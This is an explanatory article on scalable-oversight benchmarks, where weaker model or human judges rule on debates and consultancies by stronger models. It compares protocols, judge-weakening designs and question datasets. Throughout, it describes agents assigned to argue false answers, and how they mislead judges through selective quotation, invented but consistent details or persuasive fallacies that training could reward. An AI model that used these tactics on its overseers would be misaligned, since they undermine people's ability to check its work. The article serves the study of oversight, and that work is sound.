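# Benchmarks that test AI oversight methods with a weak judge and a stronger agent

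## What a judge and agent benchmark measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task being supervised. Developers steer large language models mostly through feedback. A person or a second model scores an output or ranks it against another, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored higher. When people give the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scorer has to be able to tell good work from bad. Several proposed methods, of which debate between two AI systems is the best known, are meant to keep the feedback accurate once the scorer can no longer do that unaided. Researchers test these methods on benchmarks in which a deliberately weaker judge rules on the work of a stronger model, using questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

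*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. People can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly jointed robot, but they can recognise one. Tasks are harder still to supervise when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, because feedback then starts to reward flawed answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Raters' random errors matter less because they roughly average out over many examples. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce longer or flattering answers if a rater reliably prefers them.

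### Testing oversight on questions somebody can check

Any remedy for this is hard to test, because the task must be too hard for the judge to check without help, yet someone must be able to tell whether the judge got it right. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task at which a model already beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model by any means except expert help, which includes anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess the result. In an example the paper borrows from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without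 asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

A full programme of this kind has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task properly, and the experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. The outer loop repeats this with different oversight strategies until the researchers can say whether any strategy of that type works, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is to become good enough to get the inner loop right the first time, without experts to catch mistakes.

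Success on such a benchmark supports conclusions about later systems only by extrapolation. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, experts using the same protocol should get reliable answers beyond their own level. That is plausible, but an agent more capable than every expert may mislead people in ways that a weaker one could not.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in their own trial. Participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not retrain it, and the answer key of an existing dataset replaced the experts. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the full story. Each participant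 answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat the model's own best result by about ten points on both tasks. However, participants learned the right answer after each question, which they wouldn't in real oversight, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, and the design required participants who did worse than the model on their own.

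*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect either way. When the AI was better than the person, the team typically did worse than the AI alone. A rise in overall accuracy can also hide a failure to correct the AI's errors, which is the purpose of oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and found that raters with assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

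### One question under six protocols

Most later benchmarks kept the answer key, and many also replaced the non-expert with a weaker language model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did so in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to cut costs and iterate faster. They also prescribed the form of the interaction, which Bowman and colleagues had left to the participants.

The *judge* in such a benchmark is the weaker or less informed person or model that gives the verdict, and the *agent* is the stronger model whose answer or argument the judge assesses. An *oversight protocol* sets the rules for who sees what, who speaks when, and how the judge reaches a verdict. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and uses to mark the judge. The agent's advantage can be a *knowledge gap*, where it has access to information that the judge lacks, or a *capability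 gap*, where both have the same information but the agent reasons better with it. Irving and colleagues started with a knowledge gap as a substitute for a capability gap, because systems more capable than people were still rare in 2018.

A simple arithmetic question can be used with every protocol to illustrate both a capability gap and a knowledge gap. A shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25 per cent and later raises the new price by 25 per cent. Does the coat now cost 75 euros or 80? The ground truth is 75, because the cut leaves 60 euros and a quarter of 60 is 15. If the judge reads the whole question and still answers 80, there is a capability gap between it and an agent that calculates correctly. To create a knowledge gap instead, the experimenter could keep the two percentages in a ledger that only the agent can open and tell the judge only that the price changed twice.

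In *direct answering*, the judge reads the question and the two options and picks one without an agent. The ledger version allows two such baselines, one with the ledger closed, where the judge can do little better than guess, and one with it open, where the judge has everything the agent would have had. Direct answering is a baseline rather than an oversight protocol, and a protocol that cannot improve on it has not helped the judge.

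*Consultancy* adds one agent, the consultant. In the assigned form, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the correct answer. The judge sees the question, both options and the consultant's arguments, can question the consultant, and picks 75 or 80 after a set number of rounds. If there is a ledger, the consultant can quote from it, and the interface marks the quotations as genuine. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, in which one person also has to deal with one expert who may not be honest. The experiment needs some source of dishonesty, even if forcing the agent to lie looks artificial. If the agent were honest and simply more capable than the judge, the judge's best policy would be to agree with everything it said, and the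 experiment would reveal nothing about oversight.

In *open consultancy* the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judge sees the same kind of exchange and returns the same kind of verdict, but a strong agent will usually argue for 75, the correct answer. The informative cases are those where the agent mistakenly believes the answer is 80 and argues for it. Kenton and colleagues obtained their open consultancy cases without running new sessions, by keeping the assigned consultancies in which the agent was defending the answer it would have given on its own.

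*Debate* puts two agents before the judge, usually two copies of the same model, with one arguing for 75 and the other for 80. Both see the question, the ledger if there is one, and what each has said so far. They speak simultaneously or in turn, and the experiments of Kenton and colleagues use three rounds by default. The judge reads the transcript, but not any private reasoning, and picks an answer. Irving and colleagues argue for debate on the grounds that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the debater for 80 writes that a 25 per cent cut and a 25 per cent rise cancel out. Its opponent only has to reply that the rise applies to 60 euros. The judge might not have spotted the mistake alone, but can now check that one point.

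Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems demand, to show how far such narrowing could reach in principle. Let H be a judge that can do only computations whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. Without help, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q), which covers the class of problems called P. If an agent may supply a supporting statement x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) holds", the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", and each further exchange adds another layer. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially and both sides play perfectly, the same judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with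 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting the primes below a very large number shows how debate can help a weak judge. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step. Neither people nor language models are guaranteed to meet these conditions, so experiments have to test whether debate helps them.

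In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would choose itself, and the other has to oppose it. The judge still sees two opposed cases and picks 75 or 80. If the protagonist sincerely but wrongly chooses 80, the benchmark measures whether the opponent can persuade the judge to pick 75. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, both agents could name any answer, including the same one, and neither had to lie. In their experiments, however, they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie, because an agent's inclination to be honest would otherwise confound the test.

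In *proposer-critic debate*, the judge assesses one solution instead of choosing between two options. The proposer writes a solution to the question, and the critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), neither may change position afterwards, and both can be right. The judge sees the question, the solution and the speeches, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". This format suits programming and other work that produces one solution to assess, with no ready-made alternative. The natural comparison is an open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

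A judge can also return a probability instead of just picking an answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges gave probabilities after every round, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, and decided when to stop.

### What a benchmark varies, and what a verdict is for

A benchmark can vary the task, the protocol, and the pairing of judge and agent. Kenton and colleagues varied all of them, using nine tasks of 128 questions each and judges of several strengths. To test a protocol, an experimenter keeps the questions and the two models fixed and compares, for example, debate with direct answering. The result may not hold with a different judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates by one strong model to human and machine judges. The human judges became more accurate than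 they had been before the debates, while the machine judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

What counts as a good result depends on how the verdict will be used. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two uses of a protocol. It can help a judge catch a false or harmful output before anyone relies on it, or it can supply a training signal so that honesty becomes the agent's best policy. A hospital that wanted a second opinion on an AI's diagnosis would run a debate on every case. As Irving and colleagues note, a developer who trained an agent through debate could afterwards use the agent's answers without running more debates.

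If a judge's verdict is used directly, wrongly accepting that a price cut and a price rise cancel out gives one customer a wrong price. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, an agent can learn that this argument works and use it wherever it fits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training agents on such rewards, but most benchmarks only prompt an existing model to act as the agent. They therefore test the direct use of verdicts fairly directly but are only proxies for their use in training, because the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only when the debaters are fully trained.

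In the first of these tests, in 2018, Irving and colleagues showed two game-playing programs an image of a handwritten digit. The programs revealed it to a judge one pixel at a time, each trying to persuade the judge of its own label. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six pixels chosen in debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues used human debaters and QuALITY stories, with debates of one or two turns, and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Their judges had only a short time to read the story, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and let them ask questions and prolong the debate. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan and colleagues then reported gains with language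 models as debaters, again with the story hidden. These experiments all tested gaps in knowledge between judge and agent, mostly on a single dataset. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, where judge and agent saw the same material. On these tasks, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering.

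## Making the judge weaker than the agent

An experimenter can weaken a judge by withholding something from it, such as a document, an image, a tool or the chance to reason, or by choosing a less capable judge. The choice affects the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo helped a judge that could not see the story being debated. Debate was less successful on exam questions from MMLU, where the judge could read everything the debaters could. Claude 2, judging debates between more capable GPT-4 models, did no better than when it answered alone.

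### Hiding a text from the judge

Michael and colleagues developed the hidden-text design with human debaters, and Khan and colleagues automated it. Their questions come from QuALITY and concern science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges will have read them. A debate runs as follows:

1. The experimenter takes a question with its correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigns each answer to one of two copies of the same model. Both copies get the whole story. The judge gets only the question and the two answers.
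2. Each debater reasons in a private scratchpad and then writes an argument of at most 150 words, putting anything it copies from the story between quotation tags. Both write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other until the next round.
3. A program removes punctuation and capital letters from the tagged quotations and from the story, and looks for an exact match. It marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Words quoted without tags go through unchecked.
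4. The debaters read the marked transcript and write again. Three rounds give a debater the chance to criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.
5. The judge, under instructions to trust only verified quotations, reads the transcript and picks an answer. A model judge does this twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because many models favour whichever answer stands in a particular position.

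For the main results, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate, compared with 92.5% when they could read the story. GPT-4-Turbo could play every role, so the judge and debaters differed only in what they had read. Khan and colleagues consider this an advantage of the design, because weaker judges gave them confusing results.

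The gap between judge and debaters lasts only while most of the story stays hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote at most 250 characters per turn, so each round revealed no more than 1.8% of an average story. To discourage long debates, they set the judge's score as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped at 70% for the correct answer scored about −0.51, and another round would improve that score only if it raised the probability above about 72.5%. Without this penalty, the judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story. In practice, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story.

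Hiding a text is also pointless if the judge already knows what it contains. The human judges in that study began nearly undecided, assigning each answer a probability of 45% to 55% in 91% of debates. Model judges are a bigger concern because the stories are in the public domain and probably in their training data. However, model judges scored 48% without help, which suggests that they were not answering from memory.

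Showing the judge only short extracts from what the agent has read imitates a supervisor who has no time to read it all, such as a manager who must approve a deal after reading only a few clauses of a long contract. The imitation is good when the evidence is written down and a short extract can settle the question, but poor when the agent reasons better than the judge or when its advantage is something it learned in training and can't quote from a source.

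### Quotations or arguments

In an appendix on their tasks, Kenton and colleagues object that the quotation checker, rather than the debate, may account for most of the accuracy on QuALITY. They base this on two results from Khan and colleagues. The first is that judges were no more accurate after extra rounds, even when there were as many as six. This suggests that the opening statements were enough to settle the question, and that pointing out flaws in an opponent's case, which is central to the theory of debate, added nothing.

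The second result comes from a test in which debaters could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. Judges were most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only arguments, which made it easier for a debater with the wrong answer to lie. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read. Kenton and colleagues point out that people supervising very capable systems may not have a tool that verifies the evidence.

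Other findings support this. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, one cause was that the debater with the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

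However, the checker can't be the whole explanation, because consultants had it too and model judges still scored 22 points lower with consultancy than with debate. A dishonest consultant can mislead a judge by choosing which genuine passages to quote. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote what was left out. On QuALITY, then, debate seems to help largely because a second debater searches the story for evidence against the first. That would be useful wherever trustworthy sources exist, but it is weak evidence that debate helps a judge follow reasoning that it couldn't follow alone. An experiment meant to show that debate does this should at least include a run with quotations only.

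### A knowledge gap with a dial

The judge can use the quotation checker freely, and the checker is almost never wrong about the wording. An experiment from April 2026 tested what happens when checks are limited and less reliable. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and generated 106 questions about them, each of which required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's.

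Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge had not read the description, but before giving its verdict it could put a fixed number of questions to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. With each question, the judge asked whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Raising the number of questions narrowed the knowledge gap between the judge and the debaters.

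The judge was either the same 70B model or an 8B Llama model. With three debates on each question, each judge gave 318 verdicts in most settings. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not run |

A few queries made both judges worse, so errors did not fall steadily with more checking. The 70B judge got about 6 debates wrong with no queries and about 30 with two. Its perfect score at 20 queries is weak evidence of a recovery because it covers only 39 debates. Even if the dishonest side won 5.3% of the time, as it did at five queries, the judge would get all 39 right about one time in eight. The 8B judge could not attempt 20 queries because it ran out of room for the text.

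The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without oracle queries but wrong with them, and found two kinds of failure. In one, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, the oracle denied it, and the honest side lost credibility. In the other, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as evidence for the dishonest side. The first kind made up about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors, and the second made up about 80% of the 8B judge's.

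The wrongful denials leave the finding uncertain because they may come from a badly built oracle rather than from limited checking. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the oracle returned "no". If such replies caused 60% of the rise at two queries, the dishonest side would have won about 5% of debates before the 70B judge with an accurate oracle. That is still more than 1.9%, but the estimate is rough because the 60% covers all settings combined. The 8B judge's errors are harder to attribute to the oracle, which was right about the irrelevant statements, but the 8B judge's results also changed less, with a difference of only nine debates between no queries and one.

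The top row of the table is also relevant to the dispute about quotations. With no queries, the judge had no verified evidence, and the dishonest side could have made up any history. Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail under these conditions, yet the 70B judge was right 98% of the time. Perhaps arguments alone can reveal the truth, or Llama is poor at arguing for false answers, or the correct answers sounded more plausible from the start. The experimenter reported no run in which the judge answered without a debate, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

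### A smaller or older model as judge

An experimenter can create a capability gap by showing the judge everything but using a weaker model for it. This setup comes closest to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. Elasky and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-122B with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, and Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4.5. In one of their programming tasks, the judge already has the proposed program, so a critic has to show why the program fails, for instance by naming an input that breaks it, rather than merely find a passage.

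The judge can also ignore the agents and rely on its own view of the question, which hiding a text from it would prevent. A more serious problem is that smaller models are usually worse at many things at once. An experimenter wants a judge that can't answer the question but can follow an argument about it, and a small model may be unable to do either. In the tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after reading a debate, and was probably too weak to learn anything from one. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone, but it was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability. Of the two informative judges left, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.

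*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports a similar lower limit on judge ability. All the judges ranked the same four debaters in the same order except the weakest, Mistral 7B, which could hardly tell them apart. The paper attributes this to trouble with long texts and with following instructions. With a judge this weak, a benchmark would show no benefit from any protocol.

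Even among usable judges, the best protocol can depend on the judge, which a benchmark with a single judge would not show. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two agents work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With the same agents, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones.

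Kenton and colleagues suspect that models prefer text from their own family, because both Gemini judges in their study rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest. A human judge would not share this preference, so when the judge and agent come from the same family, it is safer to repeat the test with a judge from another developer.

### Tools, images and private reasoning

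Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their agents a calculator and their judge none, using 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics. This setup imitates a supervisor who receives results from equipment they can't operate. The calculator probably mattered little because of how the wrong answers were produced. The researchers had a model generate a plausible wrong answer to each problem. Because the agents would have calculators, the instructions steered the model towards mistakes in understanding, such as subtracting the wrong way round, rather than slips in arithmetic. A calculator can't settle disputes about mistakes of that kind. In the coat example, it confirms that 60 plus a quarter of 60 is 75, but doesn't help someone who thinks the two percentages cancel out. A tool gives the agent a real advantage over the judge only if the answer depends on what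 the tool can do. For later experiments, the researchers suggest code execution, web search and formal verification (checking proofs by computer).

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) uses a judge that can process only text for questions about images. Two models that can see the image answer the question, and if they disagree, each defends its answer for two rounds. The judge also receives a description of the image from each debater. It scores every premise from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, keeps those with full marks, and checks that they agree with the description from the debater who made them. On the disputed questions, the four debating models were right 31% to 55% of the time on their own. In the debates involving each model, the judge was right 59% to 61% of the time.

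The design imitates a supervisor who depends on reports of something they can't observe. Its weakness is that the debaters themselves supply the descriptions. A quotation checker compares a debater's quotes with the story, but here the judge can only check a debater's statements against each other. A model that invents a detail and repeats it consistently will pass. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge, and suggest letting the judge see part of the image. That would make the design more like the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which every pixel the judge saw was genuine.

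The judge was also larger, with 32 billion parameters to each debater's roughly 7 billion, and came from a model family trained for reasoning. It was therefore weaker only in that it could not see, and it may well have been better at weighing evidence. Some of its advantage over the debaters could come from that skill rather than from the debate.

Experimenters can also restrict the judge's reasoning. Language models often answer better if they first work through a problem in writing, which is called chain-of-thought. Kenton and colleagues let the agents do this in private, but by default the judge had to answer at once. This imitates a supervisor who has to decide quickly, and it allows the judge and agent to be the same model with the same knowledge. But it may create hardly any gap between them. When Kenton and colleagues let judges reason too, accuracy tended to fall or stay about the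 same. They suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the agents. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning as judges of critiques, and also finds little benefit. Reasoning may still help a great deal in answering the original question, so experimenters who switch it off should check how much worse the judge becomes at both judging and answering.

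### People who are not experts

A lay person is the most realistic judge if people are to do the overseeing. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts and had Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They wanted a broad difference in ability, including skill at persuasion, rather than one that depends on a single document, so they didn't hide a text from the judges. They limited each turn to 100 words to keep the judges' attention.

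A judge who has never heard of a topic such as mirror life may still reason well about it, and may be very good at spotting a contradiction, perhaps better than the debating model. The debaters' knowledge of the topic comes from training, so the judge can't check it as easily as a quotation. People also bring their own beliefs, which is why Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's opinion before the debate.

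Unlike a model, a person remembers a story from one question to the next. Khan and colleagues could therefore use only one question per story with their human judges, and had just 200 suitable questions for all their human experiments.

### Choosing a gap

Experimenters should choose how to make the judge weaker based on the situation they want to study. The last column of the table lists what to keep equal so that the result reflects the intended gap.

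| Question about oversight | Suitable gap | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Can a judge rely on an agent that has read more? | A hidden text | Model, tools and reasoning |
| Can a judge check work that it could not have produced? | A smaller or older judge | All material and tools |
| Can a judge use results from a tool that it can't operate? | A tool for the agent only | Model and text |
| Can a judge rely on reports of what it can't observe? | Images for the agent only | Reasoning ability |
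| Does a judge need time to think? | Reasoning for the agent only | Model, material and tools |
| Can ordinary people supervise the agent? | Lay human judges | The question and any documents |

A benchmark for a medical adviser that summarises patient files, for example, should hide the files from the judge, because the doctor in charge may not have time to read every page. A benchmark for an agent that writes software should use a weaker judge with full access to the code, because the reviewer can open every file and the hard part is understanding them. Hiding the code would be misleading, because it would reward a protocol for fetching lines that the reviewer could have read anyway.

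Real supervisors will often be at a disadvantage in several ways at once, which is a reason to combine gaps in a benchmark, but it is hard to tell from a combined result which gap caused it. The experiment with the fictional continents avoided this problem by running both judges at nearly every setting. With no queries, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates before the 70B judge, which lacked only the text, and 18.6% before the 8B judge, which was also the weaker model. Switching to the smaller judge therefore added almost 17 points. If the experiment had used only the 8B judge, a reader could easily have attributed the full 18.6% to the missing text.

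Kenton and colleagues built another comparison from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They used the questions in two versions, one unchanged and one with an expert's explanation that only the agents could read. The explanation is the only difference between the versions, but it isn't quite neutral, because it argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater has to find something in it to quote.

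The calculator experiment lacks such a comparison. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a weaker model than the agents and also had no calculator. Some agents ran both with and without the tool, which can show whether a calculator makes an agent more persuasive, but not how lacking one affects the judge. Measuring that would take four runs on the same problems, with the agent always keeping its calculator. A judge as capable as the agent and a weaker judge would each run with and without a calculator.

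## Choosing subjects and building questions

After deciding how to weaken the judge, the experimenters need questions on which the weakness matters. Each question needs a reliable correct answer and a wrong answer that somebody could plausibly defend. The experimenters use the correct answer to mark the judge. The judge should often fail alone, while the agent should usually know the answer. The coat question offers 75 and 80 euros as options because a hurried reader would say 80. If the options were 75 and 500, the judge would need no help, and every protocol would look equally good.

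Mistakes in the answer key also make protocols look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers with probability *a*, a share *e* of the key is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The measured accuracy is then *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, so the real difference between two protocols is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% of the key wrong, a ten-point advantage appears as eight points. The distortion can be worse if the agents are more accurate than the key, because the judge is then marked wrong for accepting their correct answers.

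### What each subject offers

| Subject | Source of the right answer | Source of the wrong answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The text | A tempting misreading | The judge may already know the text or the facts |
| Mathematics | A calculation | A solution with a slip | Faulty steps can still give the right number |
| Code | Running the program on tests | A program with a bug | Tests can miss a bug |
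| Formal logic | Derivation from stated rules | A reversed step | The errors look artificial |
| Science | Specialists | Another exam option | The agent may not know the answer either |
| Medicine | An exam key or clinicians | Another diagnosis or treatment | Practice differs between countries |
| Law | An exam guide or lawyers | The opposite ruling | Checking takes several costly experts |
| Images | An exam key | Another exam option | The agent may misread the image |

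The nine tasks of Kenton and colleagues cover all of these except medicine and law, which have no task of their own. Most come from multiple-choice collections. For these, the researchers kept the correct option and picked one wrong option at random, which is quick but can leave a wrong answer that nobody would defend. For QuALITY, they reused 400 questions that Khan and colleagues had already paired with the most tempting wrong answer. They dropped business ethics from MMLU because its questions lacked clearly correct answers.

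BoolQ needed no conversion because it already consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The articles are short, so Kenton and colleagues recommend it as a first check of a new protocol, although models probably know many of the facts without reading them. TruthfulQA takes its wrong answers from falsehoods that models tend to imitate, so they are plausible by design. But some of its questions are ambiguous, which a debater can exploit.

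GSM8K answers are numbers, and a wrong number alone gives a debater little to argue about. Kenton and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs for each problem, and ran them. They used a program that produced the number in the answer key as the correct answer, and one that produced a different number as the wrong answer. In the coat problem, a judge might have to choose between a program that computes `80 * 0.75 * 1.25` and one that computes `80 * (1 - 0.25 + 0.25)`.

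The mistakes in the wrong programs are a model's own, so they are likely to be more natural than mistakes written on request. But a strong model makes few mistakes. If it solves a problem 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is about a 19% chance that all 32 programs will be right, which leaves the experimenter without a wrong answer. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, the chance is about 72%. The experimenter then has to use a weaker model to write the programs, and its mistakes may be too crude for a strong debater to defend.

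PrOntoQA consists of logic problems that a program generates from invented rules, so it tests care in following rules more than knowledge. A problem might state that Fae is a cat and that cats are not herbivorous, and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The dataset supplies a correct chain of reasoning, and Kenton and colleagues made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not". The answer key is certain, and the program can generate as many new problems as anyone needs. However, the wrong chain contradicts the problem, so a judge can find the error without a debater by comparing the two line by line.

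GPQA's questions on biology, chemistry and physics may be too hard for the agents. If neither debater knows the answer, the judge hears only guesses. The version with the expert's explanation removes this risk, but the debaters' job then resembles the QuALITY task more than scientific reasoning. The two versions therefore differ in the agents' competence as well as in what the judge lacks.

Kenton and colleagues also recorded how often their agent, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the correct answer by itself. It did so on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions, which came from MMMU, a set of college-level problems. An agent that knew 42% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 71% on two-answer questions. On the 29% of image questions that the agent got wrong, the debater assigned the correct answer was defending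 one it would have rejected. A poor result for debate on such questions may be due more to the debaters than to the protocol.

### Marking the error as well as the answer

An answer key shows whether a judge was right, but not whether the judge had a good reason. Suppose an agent is working out the price of a coat after a cut and then a rise. It writes that the cut leaves 60 euros, the rise adds a quarter of 80, and the coat therefore costs 80. The error is in the second step. A judge who rejects the solution because "the cut can't leave 60" reaches the right verdict, but would reject a correct solution for the same reason.

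In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) published five datasets with marked errors, meant to expose such cases. They argue that the marked errors are especially useful when debate gets worse on harder questions. Accuracy alone can't show whether the judge is following the arguments less well or debaters on both sides have started to rely on false but persuasive claims. The second would be more worrying, because training would then reward dishonesty even in the debater with the right answer.

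| Dataset | Subject | Size | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | 95 questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 altered expert solutions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 191 questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 wrote drafts and experts revised most of them |
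| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, Lojban | 113 questions with 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers |
| Python650 | Competition programming | 648 programs, about half with a bug | GPT-4 added bugs to people's programs |

For the theorem questions, the researchers started with 187 problems with expert solutions. They split each solution into numbered steps and had GPT-4 introduce an error, identify its location and explain its effect. They then checked everything by hand and discarded almost half the problems, some because the original solution was wrong or too brief to verify, others because GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error. Four of the flawed solutions to the remaining 95 problems still ended in the correct answer.

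Good wrong answers to the science questions were sometimes hard to find. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists, most with doctorates, for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. The specialists revised 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. The researchers changed the answer options in 19 questions, most often because the specialists could not argue adequately for any of the existing wrong options. These questions came from the best-checked part of GPQA, so a random wrong option from an ordinary exam is probably indefensible at least as often.

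For CELS, surgeons, general practitioners, lawyers and Lojban speakers checked every sentence and marked those that were false, illogical or misleading. Lojban is a constructed language whose grammar a computer can check. Each Lojban question asks which of two sentences is grammatical. One comes from a random sentence generator, and the other is the same sentence scrambled. Few people know Lojban, so almost any human judge would be a non-expert.

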